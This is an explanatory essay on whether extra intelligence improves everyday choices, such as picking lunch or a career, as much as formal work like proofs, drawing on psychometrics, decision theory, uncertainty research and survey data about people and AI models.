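# How much extra intelligence improves everyday decisions compared with formal reasoning

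## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Returns to ability are the improvement in results on a task that comes with a given increase in the intelligence of the person, or the capability of the AI model, doing it. They differ from task to task. Psychologists have studied them for about a century, mostly by comparing people's intelligence test scores with their school marks, earnings and health. They now also matter to people who forecast the effects of AI, because models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, and it is unclear how far such gains carry over into ordinary judgement.

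In "Superintelligence is already here, today", a March 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, the economist Noah Smith suggests that extra intelligence may help less with everyday choices than with mathematics. His example is Terence Tao, whom many people consider the best mathematician in the world. Smith writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that on where to eat or which films are best, Tao will sound "like a fairly smart normal dude". Smith predicts that AI will eventually surpass Tao at mathematics. He gives only a "nonzero chance" to the idea that it will never get much better than the most thoughtful people at picking a restaurant or recommending a film, possibly because nothing could. He raises this as an aside in an essay that argues AI will transform science anyway through its speed and memory.

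The mathematical half of the prediction has come true. The mathematician Lin Lin (2026) wrote in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that the machines behind OpenAI's seven hundred papers of October 2026, and behind November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived. The half about lunch is still in dispute. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI and its safety, that AI will soon far exceed the most capable humans at "virtually every cognitive task". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence in much the same way. If Smith is right, "virtually every" needs an exception that covers a good part of what people do in a day.

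His evidence is thin: how Tao would sound, and the observation that chatbots do not seem much cleverer in conversation than they did a year earlier, although AI has improved at mathematics, coding and forecasting. Both are impressions of how someone or something talks, and a person could sound ordinary when discussing restaurants and still choose better ones than most people do. Tao has also spent his life on mathematics and presumably has no comparable training in choosing lunch, so the contrast mixes ability with practice. A fairer comparison would use people who differ in ability but have equal practice at both tasks.

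### A comparison of slopes

The return to ability on a task is the rate at which results improve as ability increases. If R(a) is the average result of people with ability a, the return at that point is the derivative R′(a), which is the slope of a graph of results against ability. The claim is that R′(a) is smaller for choosing lunch than for proving theorems. Smith's prediction about AI extends the graph beyond the ablest person alive. He suspects that results in mathematics keep improving past that point, while results in choosing lunch barely improve.

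Data on people can test the prediction only within the range of human intelligence. Performance might stay flat between an ordinary person and Tao and then rise, if some everyday problems can be solved only by a mind well beyond his. It might also rise through the whole human range and level off just above it. So even a perfect study of human intelligence would leave part of the prediction untested, and we would need studies of AI models to test the rest.

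Comparing gains in everyday decisions with gains in formal reasoning also requires a common unit. Researchers can express results on both tasks relative to how widely people differ at them, as a share of the headroom (the gap between present performance and the best possible), or in money or welfare. These conversions can disagree. Suppose most people already choose a lunch nine-tenths as good as the best one within walking distance. An adviser who always found the best one would close all of the headroom but improve the meal by only a ninth. Smith's remark that it may not be mathematically possible to do much better is a claim about the size of the headroom, and it could be true even if ability helped a great deal in closing it.

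People often confuse the claim about slopes with two weaker claims. The first is that able people sometimes decide badly. This is certainly true, but it leaves open how steeply decisions improve with intelligence. A professor who picks a poor pension fund may still pick better than most of her neighbours. The second, also true, is that AI remains bad at some tasks. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes about it in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Smith accepts this second claim and adds that humans are jagged too, since chimpanzees have better working memory and his rabbit has better hearing.

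Testing Smith's claim takes at least two models, or two groups of people, that differ in general ability, because one model's scores don't show how much each skill improves as ability rises. For example, if a model scores 30 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 10 on a test of restaurant advice, and its successor scores 90 and 70, the successor is still worse at restaurant advice. But it has gained 60 points on each test, so Smith's claim fails. If the older model had instead scored 30 and 65, and the newer one 90 and 68, the claim would hold, because the restaurant advice was decent from the start and improved by only 3 points.

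### Ability in people and capability in models

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is what intelligence tests measure in people. The definition sounds circular, and the psychologist Edwin Boring, who published it in 1923, knew it was narrow. Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes him as calling it the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests. Experts have not settled on a better one since. Brock notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed.

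The tests are useful because their scores are correlated. People who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at completing number series, rotating shapes in their heads and repeating lists of digits backwards. The correlations are moderate, with many individual exceptions, but they are nearly always positive. Psychologists summarise the overlap as a single general factor called *g*, which is roughly the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of what they share. They calculate *g* by comparing people with one another, so it describes how human scores vary. Nobody has found a corresponding organ or substance in the brain.

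IQ points report how someone ranks against others of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, then set the average for each age at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, at 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than the scores of about 98 people in 100. Because the scale only ranks people, no one has shown that the step from 100 to 115 adds the same amount of anything as the step from 130 to 145. Brock's main complaint against AI developers is that they treat intelligence as a quantity without having justified that assumption.

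The complaint weakens some arguments more than others. The claim that returns to intelligence diminish depends on the scale, because stretching the upper end of the ability axis turns a straight line into a flattening one. A comparison between two tasks doesn't depend on the scale in this way. If an abler person writes much better proofs than someone else but chooses only slightly better lunches, that remains true whatever numbers we attach to the two people. (The ratio of the two slopes at any point stays the same under every relabelling of the axis that preserves the order.) Smith's claim needs an agreed order of ability and a sensible unit for results, but it does not need intelligence to be a quantity like weight.

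Most evidence about people comes as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements go together. A correlation of 0.3 between ability and some result means that people one standard deviation above average in ability are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in the result. Of two people picked at random, the abler one will have the better result about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67%. The 60% and 67% figures assume that ability and results follow bell curves. A correlation also falls when luck or careless scoring adds noise to the results.

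For AI models, the counterpart of ability is capability, meaning how well a model does across a broad set of tests. A model can take an IQ test, but its score would not mean what a person's does. An IQ is a rank among people of the same age, and a model has no age group. More importantly, human abilities go together in a known pattern, so a psychologist who sees one result can guess at others. With models, such guesses often fail. A participant in the discussion of *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* on the forum LessWrong observed that when we see an AI do one thing, we tend to judge it like a person who could do that thing, and so misjudge what else it can do. For example, early chatbots could write a passable sonnet and then miscount the letters in one of its words, a mistake hardly any human poet would make.

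In November 2025, Tao commented on a popular drawing that showed AI as a spiky shape laid over the round disc of human ability. He thought it was better than the picture of a single ladder from subhuman to superhuman, but still far too simple, because the space of cognitive tasks is "extremely high-dimensional". He wrote that AI tools now beat human experts in many directions within that space, though such directions are still sparse, and that human performance is very spiky too.

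Capability still has some use as a yardstick, because scores on different AI tests tend to rise together from one generation of models to the next, which gives an average some meaning. But developers have trained their models heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can mark the answers. If a new model improves far more in mathematics than in restaurant advice, some of the difference may come from this training, which is the same problem that Tao's training raises.

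### Stakes and formality

An everyday decision is an ordinary personal choice or judgement, usually one with partial information and no agreed correct answer. The researcher Douglas Guilbeault remarks in a June 2026 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that people outside the laboratory mostly decide with very little data. A formal task, such as a proof, a program or a logic problem, has explicit rules and an answer that someone can check.

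It is easy to slide from "everyday" to "unimportant", and the slide causes trouble. Stakes are how much someone gains or loses between a good decision and a bad one. They vary independently of formality:

| | Formal: explicit rules, checkable answer | Informal: partial information, no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Solving a sudoku | Choosing where to have lunch |
| **High stakes** | Calculating the load on a bridge | Choosing a career |

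The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the same distinction as this table in a 2026 note on automation. He expects that people will be able to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will keep the work that is "hard to formalize but still essential". That work can include the most consequential decisions a person or a company makes.

Smith's two examples differ in both formality and stakes. Research mathematics is formal, and Tao's reputation depends on it, while lunch is an informal decision that matters little. The contrast could therefore arise simply because even very clever people don't think hard about lunch. To rule that out, one would compare tasks with similar stakes, either the sudoku with the lunch or the bridge with the career, and see whether ability still mattered less for the informal task.

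Most studies vary either the stakes of a task or its formality, but not both, so readers should check which one changed. Offering people money for right answers to logic puzzles raises the stakes but leaves the task formal. Testing a model on sudokus and then on restaurant recommendations changes the formality but keeps the stakes low. If more capable models gain little on the recommendations, that is evidence about low-stakes everyday decisions, and a claim about high-stakes ones, such as career choices, would need further evidence.

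Real decisions also tend to mix formal reasoning with everyday judgment. A home buyer can calculate which of two mortgages costs less over ten years, but not whether they will still want to live in the home by then. Forecasting is harder to classify, because no set of rules yields the winner of an election, yet the result shows whether the forecast was right. Smith lists forecasting with mathematics and coding among the things AI has become much better at. If he is right to group them, having a checkable answer may matter as much as having explicit rules.

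### How to score a choice without an answer key

A person can check a proof line by line, as can a computer if the proof is in a suitable formal language, but an everyday decision, such as which film to watch, can't be checked that way. Researchers have four other ways to judge whether such a decision was good, and each can bias the comparison with mathematics.

Researchers can judge everyday decisions by checking whether they are consistent. Someone who prefers a comedy to a thriller, the thriller to a western, and the western to the comedy has made a mistake somewhere. So, arguably, has someone whose choice changes when the same films are described in different words. The main advantage of this method is that it requires no opinion about the films. But a viewer can be perfectly consistent and still choose bad films every week. Consistency is also closely related to logic, so a study that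 relies on it is partly testing formal reasoning and will probably find that intelligence helps.

Later outcomes are closer to what people care about: whether the viewer watched to the end, whether the diner fell ill, whether the graduate still had a job five years later. But they depend partly on luck, and researchers have to decide which ones count. If they count only income, they will classify a banker's move into teaching as a mistake because it pays less, even if the banker loves the new job.

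Experts' ratings avoid the wait. Critics can grade the film, or a panel can grade the viewer's stated reasons for choosing it. But experts have their own tastes, and panels may reward a fluent explanation, which able people are good at producing whether or not they choose well. Smith rates Tao informally in this way, by how he would sound, and still finds him ordinary.

The remaining measure is the chooser's own satisfaction, since the chooser is surely the best authority on a matter of taste. But viewers rate only the film they saw, not the one they passed over. People also use a ten-point scale differently, and cheerful people enjoy most things. If more intelligent people are also more demanding, they could choose better films and report liking them less.

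Random noise in any of these scores makes the returns to ability look smaller than they are. By a standard formula in psychology, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose that ability has a true correlation of 0.5 with both skill at proofs and skill at choosing films, and that the ability test and the marking of proofs each have a reliability of 0.9, while a single satisfaction rating has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlations would be 0.45 for proofs and 0.26 for films, which would seem to confirm Smith's claim even though it is false in this example.

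More data would fix much of this. Averaging ten film ratings per person would raise reliability to about 0.8 and the correlation for films to about 0.43, almost the same as for proofs. But averaging removes only random error, so if a panel favored good talkers, that bias would remain.

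## Why might extra ability improve an everyday choice less than a proof?

Smith gives no mechanism for his suspicion, but at least four could make him right. The task may be so easy that most people already do it well. The options may be so alike that choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The result may depend on facts that people cannot work out by reasoning. Or further thought may take more time and effort than the improvement justifies. None of these applies to all everyday decisions, and some apply to formal tasks too.

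### Easy tasks leave little headroom

Psychologists who build tests often use item response theory, which models the chance P that a person succeeds at a task as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates more able people from less able ones. (The letter a no longer stands for ability, as it did in R(a).) Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The graph of P against θ is S-shaped. It is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle, and flat again as success becomes certain. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing very capable AI, describes a simpler version called the Rasch model, in which a equals 1 for every task.

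The return to ability is the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. With a = 1, a person at θ = 1 succeeds at an easy task (b = −2) 95% of the time, and a more able person at θ = 3 succeeds 99% of the time. At a hard task (b = 2), they succeed 27% and 73% of the time. The same difference in ability raises the success rate by 4 percentage points on the easy task and 46 on the hard one. If finding an acceptable lunch is easy and proving a theorem is hard, this alone could explain Smith's impression.

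The curve is flat at the bottom too. On a theorem with b = 6, the less able person succeeds less than 1% of the time and the more able person about 5%. So the gains from extra ability in mathematics can look small until ability gets close to the difficulty of the problems, and then they rise quickly.

Researchers who compare AI models face the same ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve to place models and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, on one scale of capability and difficulty. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies a related method to commercial models. It gives a benchmark less weight in ranking the strongest models when they all score near the maximum, because the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. A test of everyday advice that every recent model passes would show almost no benefit from extra capability,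 even if the models differed greatly on harder questions.

The gain on the easy task is only about four percentage points, but the more able person's odds of success are about 7.4 times as high on both tasks. On the easy one, they rise from 20 to 1 to 148 to 1, so failures fall from about one in 21 to one in 149. A diner can ignore that difference when a failure means a dull sandwich, but not when it means eating a poisonous wild mushroom.

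Small gains in accuracy also matter when accuracy is already high, if a task has many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) considers a model that gets each step right with probability p, never corrects itself, and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. The longest task it can finish half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens that task from about 14 steps to about 69.

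They then tested models on a task that required neither knowledge nor planning. Each model received a list that paired common words with numbers, and had to keep a running total of the numbers as the words appeared one at a time. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Contrary to the simple formula, a model's error rate also rose as its earlier mistakes accumulated, except in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

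So the headroom argument fails for long chains of steps. But this helps Smith's case, because a proof is such a chain and one false step can invalidate it, while choosing lunch is more or less a single step. Everyday life also has long chains, such as renovating a house, but people can usually fix a mistake before later work depends on it.

Extra ability can also help little on a hard task if the value of a is low. If a is 0.25 and b is 2, the same gain in ability raises success only from 44% to 56%. A low value of a means that success depends only weakly on ability, but it doesn't explain why. Two possible reasons are that the options hardly differ and that nobody has the relevant facts.

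### Choosing wrongly between similar options costs little

Being right more often is worth little if mistakes have small consequences. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, the decision theorists von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) calculated how little money a mistake can lose in experiments that pay volunteers for good judgement. In one of their examples, a volunteer says which of two objects is brighter and earns the same amount for a right answer whichever object it is. The best rule is to name the object that is more likely to be brighter.

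A volunteer who uses a bad rule, and refuses to name the first object until 75% sure of it, loses only about 8% of the winnings that the best rule would bring. Any threshold between 25% and 75% does at least as well. Even a volunteer who picked a new threshold at random every time would lose no more than 12%. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because the graph of expected winnings against the threshold is nearly level around its highest point. The calculation assumes that the volunteer is equally likely to have any degree of certainty. The loss is even smaller if the objects are very easy or very hard to tell apart.

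Many researchers had noticed flat maxima before, usually with dismay, because they make it hard to improve people's decisions by paying them for good ones. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also found them reassuring, arguing that the world works as well as it does because even seriously stupid decisions usually do little harm.

Their examples concern the rule a person follows. A simple model covers the quality of the judgement itself. Suppose one of two restaurants is better than the other by an amount Δ, in money or in some unit of enjoyment. A judge estimates the difference with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The judge picks the worse restaurant when the error is large enough to reverse the sign of the difference. This happens with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Each such mistake costs Δ, so the expected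 loss is

L = Δ · Φ(−Δ/s)

With Δ = 1 and s = 2, the judge loses 0.31 on average, compared with 0.5 for someone who tosses a coin. Halving s to 1 cuts the loss to 0.16. But if the restaurants differ by only 0.1, the same improvement in judgement cuts the loss from 0.048 to 0.046, which nobody would notice. If they differ by 10, the judge nearly always picks the better one with either value of s. For a given s, the loss is greatest when Δ is about three-quarters of s. Good judgement is therefore most useful when the options differ enough for the choice to matter, but not so much that the better one is obvious.

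The options in an everyday choice are probably often about equally good, because people seldom consider options they know to be terrible, and terrible restaurants tend to close. Near-ties are less common in mathematics. A proof with one invalid step may be worth nothing, although mathematicians sometimes repair such a proof or salvage an idea from it.

Even when the payoff is nearly flat around the best choice, small errors matter if the sums are large. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concede that a loss of 1% on a billion-dollar decision is still ten million dollars. Better judgement also matters more when there are many options. Suppose the values of the restaurants in a city follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Measured from the city's average restaurant, the best restaurant on a list has an average value of M,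 and the judge's pick has an average value of M/√(1 + s²). M is 0.56 for a list of two and 2.51 for a list of a hundred. Halving s from 2 to 1 therefore improves the pick by 0.15 for the list of two and by 0.65 for the list of a hundred. So better judgement adds little for someone deciding between two cafés, but it could add a good deal for an assistant that compares every restaurant in town.

### Some error survives perfect reasoning

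A judge's estimate can be wrong because the judge misused the available information or because the information was incomplete. If these two errors are independent, their variances add:

s² = r² + u²

Here r is the error that better reasoning could remove, and u is irreducible error, which remains however well the judge reasons. If Δ = 1 and s = 2, as before, and u = 1.7, then r is about 1.05. A perfect reasoner would reduce r to zero, but this would lower s only to 1.7 and the expected loss only from 0.31 to 0.28, a reduction of about a tenth.

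Machine learning researchers make much the same distinction. They call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic if it comes from the learner's ignorance. A gambler who doesn't know whether a coin is biased can find out by tossing it many times, but still won't know how the next toss will land. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, describes an idealised case in which the facts fully determine the answer and the data contain no mistakes. All the uncertainty in that case is epistemic, so enough data or prior knowledge can in principle remove it.

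A proof is close to this ideal because a reader can check each step using only the axioms, the definitions and the earlier lines. In the loss formula, u is zero, so better reasoning can remove the whole error. A new proof may be extremely hard to find, but the difficulty lies in the search, not in missing facts. (The axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, but mathematicians seldom meet these in ordinary work.) When Tao chooses which problem to work on next, he lacks facts he needs, such as whether the problem will be solved within a year and whether anyone will care. This part of a mathematician's work is more like choosing a career than writing a proof.

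A diner who picks a restaurant from its reviews doesn't know that the chef is ill tonight or that a birthday party has booked the next table. A cleverer diner with the same reviews wouldn't know either.

### Better information could change the answer

The main reply is that error is irreducible only given the information someone has. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives an example in which two groups of objects overlap when only one feature is measured, so no learner can reliably classify the objects in the overlap. Measuring a second feature separates the groups completely. Similarly, a restaurant's price and average rating may leave it uncertain whether a particular person will enjoy the food. Much of that uncertainty may disappear if an assistant also knows that she hates coriander, ate Thai food yesterday and walked out of the last place that played loud music.

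The kind of information matters more than the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) identifies cases in which no amount of further data from the usual source would help, but one observation from a different source would settle the question. For example, you can find out whether a diner likes coriander by asking her, but not by reading a thousand more reviews by strangers.

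A new fact can make a prediction less certain. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, gives the example of a property whose other features make a sale look almost impossible. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue raises the chance of a sale towards one half, which makes the forecaster less sure of the outcome. On average, though, relevant facts reduce this kind of uncertainty.

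Suppose an assistant's knowledge of the diner lowers u from 1.7 to 0.8 while its reasoning stays ordinary, with r at 1.05. Under the loss formula, the expected loss falls from 0.31 to 0.22, a bigger improvement than perfect reasoning achieved with the old information. If the assistant also reasons perfectly, the loss falls to 0.11. Perfect reasoning reduces the loss by 0.03 without the extra facts and by 0.12 with them, about four times as much. The value of 0.8 is invented, and real assistants may come nowhere near it, but in this example good information makes intelligence more useful whatever the exact figure.

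Having more information about a person may also make intelligence more necessary. A learner with more features to consider finds it harder to work out how they combine, as both *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* and *JUCAL* note, and needs more examples to do it. An assistant with ten years of a woman's restaurant bills has to decide whether she stopped ordering fish because she dislikes it, because her favourite fish restaurant closed, or because she was pregnant that year.

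A second reply does not depend on new information. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, describes a disagreement among researchers over whether to call error irreducible when the best model of a given type cannot remove it, or only when no possible model could. By the looser standard, much everyday error might be irreducible for people even though a mind that finds patterns they cannot see in the same reviews could reduce it. Smith's suggestion that nothing could do much better requires the stricter standard. It is hard to show that error meets that standard, because the failure of every method tried so far does not rule out a better one.

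Still, some of the missing facts do not exist yet. Nobody can look up whether a graduate will still enjoy law in fifteen years, and there may be firm limits on how well anyone can predict events and lives. The argument that better information would help is much stronger for lunch, which is an hour away and resembles hundreds of earlier lunches.

### Thinking costs time and effort

Even a mind that could reason perfectly would not always do so. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes how a computer could decide how much to reason. The paper's "expected value of computation" is the improvement a system can expect from further computing, minus the value of the resources used. It depends partly on the stakes and on how good the system's best default action already is. When it is negative, the system should stop and act.

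The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. In their account, the best way for someone to make a decision is the one that maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

They call a mind that does well by this standard resource-rational. They argue that evolution and learning have mostly done the calculation already, leaving people with rules of thumb such as taking the first option that is good enough. They do not claim that people repeat the calculation whenever they choose a sandwich, since that would itself take effort. A rule of thumb can be the right one to use even though it will sometimes miss the best option.

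The value of extra thought depends on the stakes. Suppose an hour of thought would reduce s from 2 to 1, which saves 0.15 units when Δ is 1. If a unit is $10 worth of lunch, the hour saves $1.50. If a unit is $100,000 and the choice is between two houses, the hour saves about $15,000. For a person who values an hour at $20, the research is worth doing for the houses but not for lunch. Some evidence suggests that people adjust to stakes in this way. In experiments where one of two options pays off more often, people tend to spread their choices between the two, which lowers their earnings. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people gradually moved towards always choosing the better option as the payments grew.

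A little thought can bring most of the benefit of unlimited thought. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, imagine a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver pictures possible traffic scenes based on what he believes about the city, and takes the route that is faster in most of them. If all degrees of certainty are equally likely, their model implies that a driver who guesses will be right 50% of the time, one who pictures a single scene 67%, and one who pictures an unlimited number 75%. The first scene brings two-thirds of the possible gain. Even with unlimited scenes, the driver is wrong 25% of the time, because he can't learn about an accident he hasn't heard of by imagining more traffic.

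Vul and colleagues then work out how many scenes a person should picture before deciding, if picturing scenes uses up only time and a wrong choice loses as much as a right one wins. The person should picture just one, as long as acting on the decision takes less than ten times as long as picturing a scene. Someone who does this gets a larger share of decisions wrong but makes more of them in the same time, and so gains more overall.

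If everyone stops thinking early in everyday choices, more intelligent people may use their advantage to decide faster rather than better. They would choose the same lunch as everyone else in less time, and a study that measured only the quality of the lunch would miss that benefit.

The time and effort of thinking matter as much for a sudoku as for choosing lunch, because the stakes are low in both, and they stop mattering when thinking becomes quick and easy. Vul and colleagues point out that if picturing another scene took no time or effort, a person should picture infinitely many. An AI assistant that thinks for its user comes much closer to that condition than a hungry person does, so people's laziness about small decisions is a poor reason to expect that AI cannot improve them.

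Extra thinking helps most when someone can check the results. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. Fifty attempts give a 92% chance that at least one is right, and a proof checker can identify it. Dinner suggestions have no such checker, so the assistant has to rank fifty of them with the same imperfect judgement it used to produce them, and the diner can try only one tonight.

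### What each mechanism predicts

If any of these mechanisms is at work, it should leave its own pattern in studies of people and models:

| Mechanism | What studies should find | When ability should matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Little headroom | Nearly everyone does well, including less able people and older AI models | When the everyday decision is harder |
| Near-equal options | Abler people choose better slightly more often, but are hardly better off for it | When options are numerous or differ widely |
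| Irreducible error | Even the ablest people and models often get it wrong, and level off well short of perfection | When they have better information |
| Cost of thinking | Abler people decide faster but not much better | When stakes are high or thinking is cheap |

Lack of headroom and irreducible error should be the easiest explanations to tell apart. Both produce a flat line on a graph of results against ability, but the line should be near the top if headroom is lacking and lower down if error is irreducible. Offering people money for accuracy can show whether their errors are irreducible or come from avoiding the effort of thinking. If they weren't trying, payment should improve their decisions and widen the gap between more able people and the rest. Payment should do little if they lacked the facts, unless they could use the extra effort to look them up.

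The mechanisms also differ in what they imply for minds more intelligent than any human. No amount of intelligence can improve the choice of someone who already picks the best lunch available, or who is choosing between two identical lunches. Irreducible error also limits a superhuman mind, but only until it finds new information or a better way to use what it already has. The time and effort that thinking takes is the weakest support for Smith's prediction about AI, because it could explain why clever people choose ordinary lunches even if much better ones were available.

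A weak correlation between intelligence and everyday results would fit all four mechanisms, as well as the measurement error described earlier. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to report how well people did overall, how much the options differed, what people knew, and how long they took to decide.

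## Does intelligence predict how well people manage everyday decisions?

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson has long argued that intelligence predicts how well people manage everyday decisions. *Why g matters* (Gottfredson, 1997) describes *g* as essentially the ability to deal with complex information, so an able person has a larger advantage on more complex tasks. She first found this pattern in research on jobs, where intelligence matters most in the higher-level ones, and then extended it to daily life. On her view, Smith's example of lunch is unrepresentative because it is simple, while people also have to cope with benefit forms, medicine labels and loan offers.

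### Ordinary documents as a test

Part of Gottfredson's evidence comes from the National Adult Literacy Survey, which the US government commissioned to find out how well adults use everyday printed material. Kirsch, Jenkins and colleagues, who wrote the official report, describe a survey of more than 26,000 adults, with the main interviews in 1992. Each person spent about an hour on tasks involving forms, tables, maps and short texts. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. In *The Rising Complexity of Everyday Life* (2012), a lecture, Gottfredson places adults at the highest level where they have about an 80% chance of getting a task right:

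| Level | Example tasks | Adults who peak at this level | Adults at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up a bank deposit slip; find the expiry date on a driving licence | 23% | (some cannot do these) |
| 2 | Find the price difference between two show tickets; find a junction on a street map | 28% | 77% |
| 3 | Work out miles per gallon from a mileage record; write a letter about an error on a credit card bill | 31% | 49% |
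| 4 | Calculate a welfare benefit from a pamphlet; explain how two employee benefits differ | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | Work out the cost of carpeting a room with a calculator; compare two credit cards using a table | 3% | 3% |

About half of American adults could not reliably work out their car's fuel consumption, and 97% could not reliably compare two credit cards. Gottfredson attributes the difficulty more to problem solving than to reading. The harder tasks require people to make more inferences, match more pieces of information, and ignore more irrelevant details. Questions on intelligence tests get harder in much the same way.

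She treats literacy scores as a close stand-in for *g*, but they also reflect other things. Kirsch and colleagues report that a quarter of the people in the lowest level were immigrants, who may still have been learning English, and that 19% had trouble seeing print. At least two-thirds of the people in that level said they read or wrote English well, and no more than a quarter said they got a lot of help with everyday reading and arithmetic. Kirsch and colleagues say that limited skills may meet most of these people's needs. Another possibility is that they make mistakes without noticing, since someone who picks the worse credit card may never find out. Either way, the survey measures how much ability helps with certain tasks, but not how often those tasks come up.

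Some of them have high stakes. Gottfredson cites a test that gave hospital outpatients real medicine containers and documents. Among those with very low health literacy, 70% could not tell how many pills to take, compared with 13% of those with adequate literacy. (If the researchers formed the groups from scores on the same test, some gap was inevitable.)

Gottfredson also disagrees with Smith, at least implicitly, about informal tasks. In the job studies she cites, the most complex jobs tend to involve ambiguity, incomplete information, little feedback and no set procedures, which she says is "Like life itself!" If those conditions make intelligence useful, it should help more with choosing a career than with solving a sudoku. But the same jobs also require a lot of analysis. Lawyers, for example, deal with ambiguous problems and also analyze many documents, and the studies do not separate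 the effect of ambiguity from that of analysis.

### Small advantages over many decisions

The sociologist Robert Gordon (1997) compared daily life to an intelligence test. Gottfredson (2001) explains in *g, Jobs, and Life* that no single question on an IQ test measures intelligence well. Whether someone can define "ominous" depends partly on what they happen to have read. Over many questions these accidents cancel out, while the influence of general intelligence (*g*) adds up because it always pushes in the same direction. The effect of intelligence could add up in the same way over many everyday decisions, even though each depends on it only slightly.

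Suppose that the result of each decision has a correlation of r with ability, and that everything else affecting it is independent from one decision to the next. The average result of n decisions then has a correlation with ability of

√n · r / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

If r is 0.1, the correlation is 0.30 for ten decisions, 0.71 for a hundred and 0.95 for a thousand.

The correlation rises over many decisions only because luck averages out, so it doesn't refute Smith. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability gets lunches that are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation better, whether they eat one or a thousand. Intelligence could therefore predict the quality of a lifetime's lunches almost perfectly even if the difference were too small to notice. The advantage matters more when results build on one another, as with debt and illness.

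The formula also assumes that luck is the only other influence. Patience, money and health affect many decisions at once, so their effects don't cancel out. If one such trait is unrelated to ability and correlates 0.2 with every result, the correlation between ability and overall results can't rise above 0.45, however many decisions a person makes.

Gordon's comparison of life to a test also helps explain why the effects of intelligence are hard to see. People face different problems, and some get more help than others. An electrician and a doctor, for example, rarely face the same problem, so it is hard to compare how well they handle it. Someone who hears Tao's views on restaurants over dinner has only one example of his everyday judgment.

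### Counting the things that go wrong

One way to measure how well people make everyday decisions is to count the bad results. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff introduced the Decision Outcomes Inventory, a questionnaire about 41 mishaps, from bankruptcy to sunburn blisters. For most of them, respondents first report whether the mishap was possible, since only people who have booked a flight can miss one. In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff reanalysed the answers of 360 people from the Pittsburgh area who had also taken a test of decision-making competence. The test measures, among other things, whether people give consistent answers when the wording changes and whether they ignore money already spent.

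The less competent half had experienced 32.3% of the mishaps they could have had, compared with 24.8% for the more competent half. Across all scores, people one standard deviation higher in competence had mishap rates 0.26 standard deviations lower on average. Controlling for age and socioeconomic status reduced that difference to 0.15.

These figures are for decision-making competence, which overlaps with intelligence but is not the same thing. In their 2007 study, the three researchers found that competence still predicted fewer mishaps after they controlled for cognitive ability. Good decision-making may be partly a separate skill, or their tests of cognitive ability may have been too noisy to remove all of its influence. Either way, the link between intelligence itself and mishaps could be stronger or weaker than 0.26.

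The gap between the two halves varies greatly from one mishap to another:

| Mishap | Less competent half | More competent half |
|---|---|---|
| Had a utility cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% |
| Had to leave a rented home before the lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Bought clothes or shoes and never wore them | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Threw out food that had gone bad | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| Returned a rented film without watching it | 72.1% | 77.2% |
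| Got lost for more than ten minutes while driving | 60.5% | 70.6% |

The last four rows come closest in these studies to Smith's restaurants and films, and the more competent people did no better on them. Of those four differences, only the one for getting lost is statistically significant, and it is no longer significant after controlling for age and status.

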